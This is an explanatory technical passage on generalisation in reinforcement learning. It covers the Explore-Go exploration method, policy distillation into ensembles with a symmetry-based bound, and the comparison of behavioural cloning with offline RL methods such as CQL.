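Explore-Go improved the test return of both DQN and PPO over 20 seeds of 8 million steps each. It learned more slowly than the standard algorithms, and with PPO its training return was lower. The test gain with PPO therefore can't be a by-product of solving the training contexts better, an explanation that was hard to exclude for EDE.

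The comparison also put Explore-Go at a disadvantage. Weltevrede and colleagues tuned the settings for the standard agents and reused them for Explore-Go, searching only for a good value of K. The step count also includes the exploration phases, from which the main agent learns nothing. With K = 50, a phase lasts 25 steps on average. If the agent then needs 15 steps to reach the goal, it trains on only about 3 million of the 8 million steps. The researchers therefore argue that the improvement must come from the distribution of the data, not its quantity.

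The exact value of K made little difference, but performance declined when K was very small or very large. A short exploration phase produces starting states close to the original ones, while a long one uses up most of the episode and leaves few steps to train on. Episodes in Four Rooms end after 100 steps.

### Exploring more and generalising worse

If only coverage mattered, an agent that explores throughout every episode should do at least as well as one trained with Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with temporally equalised exploration (TEE), the component of EDE that varies the exploration weight across parallel copies of the agent. In their setup, the weights for the 50 copies ranged from about 0.03 to 0.45, compared with 0.01 for standard DQN. They also tested DQN with a weight of 0.5.

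The TEE agent tried a larger fraction of the reachable state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agent, yet it generalised worse. Its value error was significantly higher than Explore-Go's and fell only slowly to about the level of standard DQN. Raising DQN's exploration weight similarly made the agent explore more and gave it a more diverse buffer, but its values were no more accurate, and it also generalised worse than Explore-Go.

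The researchers also tried changing only one part of the algorithm. They put the exploration steps into DQN's replay buffer instead of discarding them. Value error rose and test return fell, even though the agent had more data from the same number of environment steps. This is probably the best evidence that the exploration steps themselves do harm.

The results don't settle why the agent did worse. It may have trained on wrong targets, or it may have trained less often on the useful steps, because exploration steps displace steps in the buffer from the agent's own attempts to solve the task. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not fully isolate or prove" the trade-off between coverage and value error.

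A direct test would hold the states fixed and change only the targets. The optimal values in Four Rooms are known, so an experimenter could train one network with correct values and others on the same states with increasing amounts of error in the values. Experiments that copy a trained Explore-Go agent into new networks come closer to this test, because the trained agent supplies the targets.

#### A result that complicates the explanation

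The October 2024 version of the comparison contains a puzzle. There, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents in 40 contexts, again in Four Rooms, and gave each of ten parallel copies of the TEE agent a fixed probability of acting at random:

ε = (i/9)^0.1, for i = 0 to 9

One copy never acted at random, and the other nine acted at random at least 80% of the time. The researchers chose this setting because it produced the most exploration.

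The TEE agent learned the optimal action in a larger fraction of the reachable states than the Explore-Go agent did, but it did worse in new contexts. This was true even in reachable contexts, where knowing the optimal action should be enough.

The distribution of errors could explain this. Suppose a route to the goal takes 15 moves and any wrong action leaves the agent stuck. A policy that is right in 95% of states, with its errors scattered at random, completes the route only 46% of the time. A policy that is right in only 90% of states succeeds in 90% of contexts if all its errors fall in the other 10%. Explore-Go trains the agent to reach the goal from each new starting state, so it may produce more routes without any errors.

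Weltevrede and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the time, that the number of reachable tasks an agent can solve matters more than the number of states in which it acts optimally. By 2026, their explanation was based on the accuracy of the values instead. The two explanations are compatible, but the earlier comparison measured optimal actions and the later one measured value error, with different versions of TEE. It is therefore unclear whether the agent that acted optimally in more states also had less accurate values.

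### Beyond Four Rooms

Weltevrede and colleagues also tried Explore-Go in several harder environments, with less consistent results:

| Environment | Base algorithm | Trained on | Seeds | Effect on test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViZDoom labyrinth | APPO | 4 goal positions | 20 | Clear gain |
| Finger Turn, from images | RAD | 30 contexts | 10 | Clear gain |
| Reacher, from images | RAD | 30 contexts | 10 | No clear gain |
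| Finger Turn and Reacher, from state vectors | SAC | 5 contexts | 30 | Slight gain, perhaps due to chance |
| Procgen, 16 games | PPO | 200 levels per game | 5 | Apparent gain in 3 games, loss in 2 |

The labyrinth comes from a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent sees a first-person view and has to find a green vest, which was in one of four places during training and one of 14 others in the test. The agent can't move the vest, so all the test contexts are unreachable. The base algorithm, APPO, is a version of PPO that collects data in parallel, and its network has a memory because a single view does not show where the agent is. Explore-Go's exploration phase lasted up to 200 of the episode's 525 steps. APPO with and without Explore-Go had similar returns in training, but the Explore-Go version did significantly better with the vest in new places.

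Finger Turn and Reacher are simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite in which the agent has to bring part of a mechanism to a target whose position varies between contexts. In October 2024, Weltevrede and colleagues reported that, with ten seeds, Explore-Go achieved better test performance in both tasks when the agent observed a short vector of numbers. With 30 seeds, they found only a slight advantage, of "questionable significance".

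With images, the gain in Finger Turn was clear even though the base algorithm, RAD, already augments its data with random crops, so exploration apparently added something that cropping did not. Images also contain more irrelevant features that a network could rely on than short vectors do, so a larger gain with images would fit the idea that Explore-Go breaks spurious correlations. But the image and vector experiments also used different algorithms and numbers of contexts, and there was no clear gain with images in Reacher.

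The Procgen results date from June 2024, when Weltevrede and colleagues first proposed the method. Explore-Go seemed to improve the test return in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and to reduce it slightly in Chaser and Ninja. The other 11 games showed no significant difference. Weltevrede and colleagues suspected that their exploration agent was poor at finding new states. In the three games with better returns, other objects move by themselves, so the state changes a lot even if the agent hardly moves. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with a better exploration agent, and the 2026 paper has no Procgen experiments.

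### Where the method may not work

In most of these tasks, the agent must reach a particular state, such as standing on the goal square, and it can still do so after an exploration phase. In a game where the agent can die or use up something it needs, exploring first may end the episode or make the task impossible to complete. Weltevrede and colleagues believe that Explore-Go can help in many other environments, but note that their evidence comes mostly from goal-reaching tasks. They also describe their benchmarks as hard to generalise in but not necessarily hard to explore, and leave open which exploration methods would produce the best starting states.

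Resetting the agent's memory could be a problem when the memory holds information the agent can't get again. In the Frozen T-Maze, the signal appears only in the starting square. If Explore-Go let the agent wander down the corridor and then erased its memory, the agent could only guess which goal was correct. Keeping the memory might work better in that maze, since random first moves would also break the link between the signal and the route. This problem doesn't arise in the Doom labyrinth, because the agent learns where the vest is by looking for it.

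The method also needs more computation when it has to train a separate exploration agent. Weltevrede and colleagues reply that this agent can learn in parallel on other hardware, using data the main agent doesn't need, and can share many of the main agent's settings.

Explore-Go generalised better despite training on fewer steps, which answers the concern about lost training data when steps are easy to collect. The experiments all took place in simulation. On a physical robot, every discarded step takes time and causes wear, and 200 random movements could break the robot or something near it. A racing drone that began each flight with random commands would probably crash before it collected any training data. Developers could restrict the exploration phase to movements they know to be safe, but the agent would then reach fewer new states, and any correlation that only the excluded states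 could break would remain in its data.

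## Copying a trained policy into new networks on wider data

In policy distillation, a newly initialised network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained policy (the teacher) on states that the developer chooses.

### A teacher can label any state

For a policy that outputs action probabilities, one common distillation loss is

loss = average over the chosen states s of ‖π_student(· | s) − π_teacher(· | s)‖²

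If the teacher gives "down" a probability of 0.9 and "left" 0.1, and the student gives 0.6 and 0.4, that state contributes 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

Behavioural cloning instead trains the student on the recorded action a, usually with the loss −log π_student(a | s). If the teacher collected the data, cloning and distillation have much the same aim. If another policy collected it, distillation still trains the student to do what the teacher would have done in each state, while cloning trains it to do what the other policy did.

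The teacher's output doesn't depend on an estimate for the next state, so errors can't spread backwards through the targets as they do in DQN. But the student still copies any mistakes the teacher makes. In the seven-square maze, a teacher that always goes right wrongly labels square 5 "right". In the coloured grid, a teacher that follows the colour rule would label all 32 reachable states by colour. Colour would then carry 2 bits of information about the label and position would carry none, so the student would learn the shortcut more firmly from the wider data than from the eight states on the optimal trajectories. Distillation on wider data therefore needs a teacher that acts well off the solution path.

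The states can come from the student too. Czarnecki et al. (2019) leave the choice of sampling policy open in their general definition of distillation. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) uses states from the student in robot air hockey. Students first train on 20,000 of the teacher's episodes, then play another 20,000 on their own, and the teacher labels the states they reach. New students then train from scratch on both sets. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) also lets the student gather the data, and combines copying with PPO updates so that the student learns from rewards as well.

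### A bound on what the student loses

In 2022, Lyle and colleagues found that a distilled policy sometimes outperforms its teacher in new contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on ensembles, asked how to distil a policy, and on what data, to get this benefit. They proved a bound for a setting in which generalising means becoming invariant to a group of symmetries.

The example is a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow, whose hand has to reach a goal in the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits on the circle, rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the four training contexts. In the test, it can be at any angle. Turning the whole scene doesn't change which torques bring the hand to the goal, so an optimal policy can ignore the rotation.

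The rotations form a group G, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. The four quarter turns form a smaller group B inside it, a subgroup. If the matrix ψ(g) applies the transformation g to a state, the optimal policy π* satisfies

π*(ψ(g)s) = π*(s)

for every g in G. The optimal trajectories in training contain only the versions of each state that B produces, and the student has to learn to ignore all of G.

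The distance between the two groups is

κ = max over g in G of (min over b in B of ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖)

κ is the distance between the transformation furthest from the training data and the nearest training transformation. This distance is the norm of the difference between their matrices, which is the most their outputs can differ for the same input of length 1. For two rotations of the plane that differ by an angle δ, it equals 2 sin(δ/2). If the training rotations are quarter turns, no test angle is more than 45 degrees from a training angle, so κ = 2 sin(22.5°) ≈ 0.77, assuming that the state consists of coordinates that rotate together.

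The student is an ensemble of N networks, trained on the same data from different random initial weights, whose outputs are averaged. With probability at least 1 − ε, its shortfall in the test contexts satisfies

J* − J_N ≤ L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))] × (κC₁ + C₂(ε)/√N)

J* is the optimal expected return and J_N is the ensemble's. The constants L_R, L_T and L_π limit how sharply the rewards, the transitions and the student's actions can change between nearby inputs. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network architecture, the training states and the states the optimal policy visits during testing. C₂ also depends on how the weights are initialised and on the chosen ε.

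The proof combines three results. After training, the average of infinitely many networks reproduces the teacher's actions on the training states, and Gerken and Kessel (2024) showed that applying any g in G to a state changes this average by at most κ times a constant. Averaging over only N networks adds an error that shrinks like 1/√N. Maran and colleagues (2023) showed that if the environment is smooth enough, small errors in the actions along the optimal trajectories reduce the return by only a limited amount.

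The term with κ covers errors that every student shares because of gaps in the data. The other term covers errors that vary with the random seed, which averaging can remove. In the coloured grid, if ten students all followed the background colour, their average would too, but if only two did, the other eight could outweigh them.

The theorem requires the teacher to be optimal in the training contexts but allows it to be arbitrarily bad everywhere else. A student can therefore outperform its teacher, because it copies only the teacher's good behaviour and may generalise it differently to other contexts.

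The other assumptions are strict. The networks are infinitely wide, the policy outputs a single number, and γL_T(1 + L_π) must be less than 1. With γ = 0.9 and L_T = 1, this means L_π < 0.11, so the student's action may change by at most 0.11 between states one unit apart. Even with L_π = 0.05, the fraction in front of the bracket is about 180 times L_R. A bound that large may be too loose to be useful for estimating the actual return, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller bound doesn't guarantee better performance.

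The theorem doesn't cover the white-background test of the coloured grid either, at least not with raw pixel values, so it applies there only by analogy. It assumes that each ψ(g) preserves the length of vectors. The squared length of a grid image is 23.5 with a blue background and 69.5 with a white one, so no length-preserving transformation can turn one into the other.

### More rotations, more students and more starting poses

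To check whether the two terms matter in practice, the researchers distilled ordinary-sized networks for the robot arm. The returns below are averages over 20 seeds, and the values of κ come from the formula above. The first three rows use a single student.

| Training rotations | Students | κ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
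| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The training return was 1.16 or 1.17 in every case, so these differences could not have been predicted from it. Going from one student to 100 cuts 1/√N by a factor of ten but only halved the gap between training and test returns, from 0.39 to 0.19. Doubling the number of rotations from four to eight nearly closed that gap with a single student.

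Each added rotation is a new training context, though, and more contexts usually help. To test the effect of wider data from the same contexts, Weltevrede and colleagues gave each of the four contexts its own starting pose for the arm as well as its own shoulder position. Pose was then correlated with rotation in the training data, much as colour is with starting arm in the grid.

They then added trajectories in which the arm started in other poses, without adding any shoulder positions. In one dataset, the new poses were those of the other three contexts, rotated to complete the set of quarter turns. In another, the poses were random.

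| Data for distillation | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting poses | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| With poses from the other contexts | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| With random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

The extra data improved the test return by about a quarter, but most of the gap remained. Random poses worked as well as the ones that completed the symmetry, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on the exact group structure in the theorem. Weltevrede and colleagues mention two possible reasons from research on data augmentation: the extra data may discourage overfitting in general, or it may make spurious correlations harder to rely on. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not test whether the students had used pose as a cue for rotation.

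### Ten students in Four Rooms

Four Rooms has no obvious symmetry of this kind, so it is a better test of whether the advice holds outside the theorem. The teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go for 8 million steps. Its return was 0.92 in training contexts and 0.74 in new ones. The students learned from one of three datasets:

- **Teacher:** the teacher's trajectories from the original starting states.
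- **Explore-Go:** the teacher's trajectories from starting states that a pure exploration policy had reached first.
- **Mixed:** half teacher trajectories and half trajectories of a pure exploration policy.

Students distilled on either of the two wider datasets did significantly better in new contexts than students distilled on the teacher's ordinary trajectories. All the students copied the same teacher, so the improvement came from the choice of states. The mixed data included states that the teacher would not normally enter, and these helped even though the teacher's labels there may have been less reliable.

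Ensembles of ten beat single students on every dataset. On wider data, a single student reached a test return of 0.72, about the same as the teacher, while an ensemble of ten reached 0.84. The ensembles' training return was 0.92 on every dataset. The gain over the teacher here therefore required averaging as well as copying.

Distilling the ensemble on the Explore-Go data took only about 12% more environment steps than training the teacher alone, or roughly a million extra steps. Training ten PPO agents separately would have taken 80 million steps. The ensemble still requires extra computation, because the developer has to train ten students and run all of them whenever the agent acts.

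### Why mixed data ruin cloning

Behavioural cloning on the mixed data gave a test return of only 0.15 for one student and 0.20 for ten. It used the same states as distillation, but the labels differed because half of the recorded actions came from a policy that ignored the goal.

Suppose the exploration policy chooses evenly among four actions and the teacher always goes down in a certain state. If each policy supplied half of the records there, a cloned student would fit them best by going down with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. In a state that only the exploration policy visited, that probability would be 0.25. A distilled student would learn to go down in both states if the teacher prefers that action in both. Averaging ten clones can't correct the cloned student's probabilities, because all ten learn from the same misleading labels.

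The cloned students still did well in the training contexts. This is probably because the teacher repeated its own routes, so most of the actions recorded along them were its own, while the exploration steps were spread over many other states. In a new layout, the student has no familiar route to follow and may repeat behaviour it learned from exploration.

Cloning benefits from wider data if a competent policy takes every recorded action. An ensemble of ten clones trained on the Explore-Go data generalised significantly better than a single clone trained on the teacher's ordinary trajectories. For robot demonstrations, the equivalent would be to put the robot in an unusual position and start recording when the expert takes over.

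### Cloning compared with offline reinforcement learning

Like cloning, offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset, but it also uses the recorded rewards. In principle, it can distinguish good actions from bad ones and improve on whoever collected the data, so it should cope better with mixed data than cloning does.

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in the Procgen games. They recorded a million steps of trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game and compared cloning with five other offline methods on 100 new levels. Cloning did best on both training and test levels, but scored lower than PPO. It also did best when half of the data came from an earlier version of the PPO agent that scored half as much as the trained one.

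These weaker data harm cloning much less than the data in the Four Rooms experiment. A half-trained PPO agent still pursues the game's reward, and many of its actions are presumably right, whereas the exploration policy in Four Rooms earned no reward.

Cloning's advantage may also have little to do with generalisation. On the data from the two PPO agents, all the methods had a similar average gap between training and test scores, and Mediratta and colleagues note that current algorithms often fail to learn all the training levels. When they trained and tested on a single level with data of mixed quality, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games.

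Mediratta and colleagues found that variety mattered more than quantity. Increasing the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, while keeping the total at a million steps, clearly raised the test scores and hardly changed the training scores. Collecting ten million steps from the same 200 levels raised both scores slightly and left the gap between them about the same. This fits the description-length argument that more data along the same paths won't stop a policy from relying on a shortcut. However, they trained a separate PPO agent for each number of levels, so the demonstrators changed too. An agent trained on 100,000 levels may rely less on features specific to any one level, and its clones could inherit that.

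Cloning also scored highest on new shopping instructions in WebShop, the simulated online shop, after training on human demonstrations. All the methods tested there began to do worse on new instructions if trained for too long, even as their training scores kept rising.

A later test on a smaller problem did not reproduce cloning's clear lead. *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL* (Lipinskas, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, compared cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL) in 40 contexts of Four Rooms. The two methods performed about equally overall, and more varied data helped both. On optimal demonstrations, both solved the training contexts almost immediately, which fits the idea that cloning's lead in Procgen came partly from learning the training levels better.

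Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, report that offline methods often fail because the policy generalises badly to states outside the data, even when it is accurate on states within the data. They found that data with wide coverage could help even if the recorded behaviour was poor. Cloning can't use such data in the same way because it has no rewards to show which actions to avoid. Wang et al. (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, responded to the reported failures by developing new offline methods and proving that these methods perform near-optimally in new contexts.

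### Value estimates that depend on irrelevant features

An offline agent can't try an action to correct an overestimate of its value, so many methods are deliberately pessimistic. CQL, for example, lowers the values of actions that are rare or absent in the data. Some researchers have suspected that too much pessimism hurts generalisation. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its size.

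In the coloured grid, for example, going down at the end of the northern arm has a true value of 0.9 on every background. Suppose the estimate is 0.85 on blue and 0.9 on the other colours, because there were less data on blue. "Down" is still the best action everywhere, but a network has to use colour to fit these estimates exactly. If every estimate were instead 10 below the true value, the errors would be much larger, but a network could fit the estimates without using colour.

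Weltevrede and colleagues proved two theorems about networks that copy a given set of pessimistic values on the optimal trajectories, again assuming infinitely wide networks and symmetries only partly present in the training contexts. If the values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a wide enough margin, the network will, with high probability, act optimally in the test contexts, however pessimistic the values are. In some settings, values that are only mildly pessimistic but break the symmetry are guaranteed to produce a suboptimal policy in the test contexts, even though they give optimal behaviour in training.

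In the robot arm experiments over 50 seeds, values with the right symmetry gave nearly optimal test returns above a certain level of pessimism, even when the pessimism far exceeded the highest possible return. Values without that symmetry never gave higher test returns, and their returns fell as the pessimism increased.

In practice, the pattern of pessimism depends on which states and actions the dataset covers, so a dataset of solution paths can make an irrelevant feature seem to affect the values. To counter this, the researchers add a consistency loss when the agent derives its policy from the values, which penalises the agent for acting differently in rotated copies of the same state. With CQL and another offline method, IQL, this generalised better than the usual practice of training on a dataset with rotated copies added. Like recolouring, the method requires the developer to know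 the symmetry in advance.
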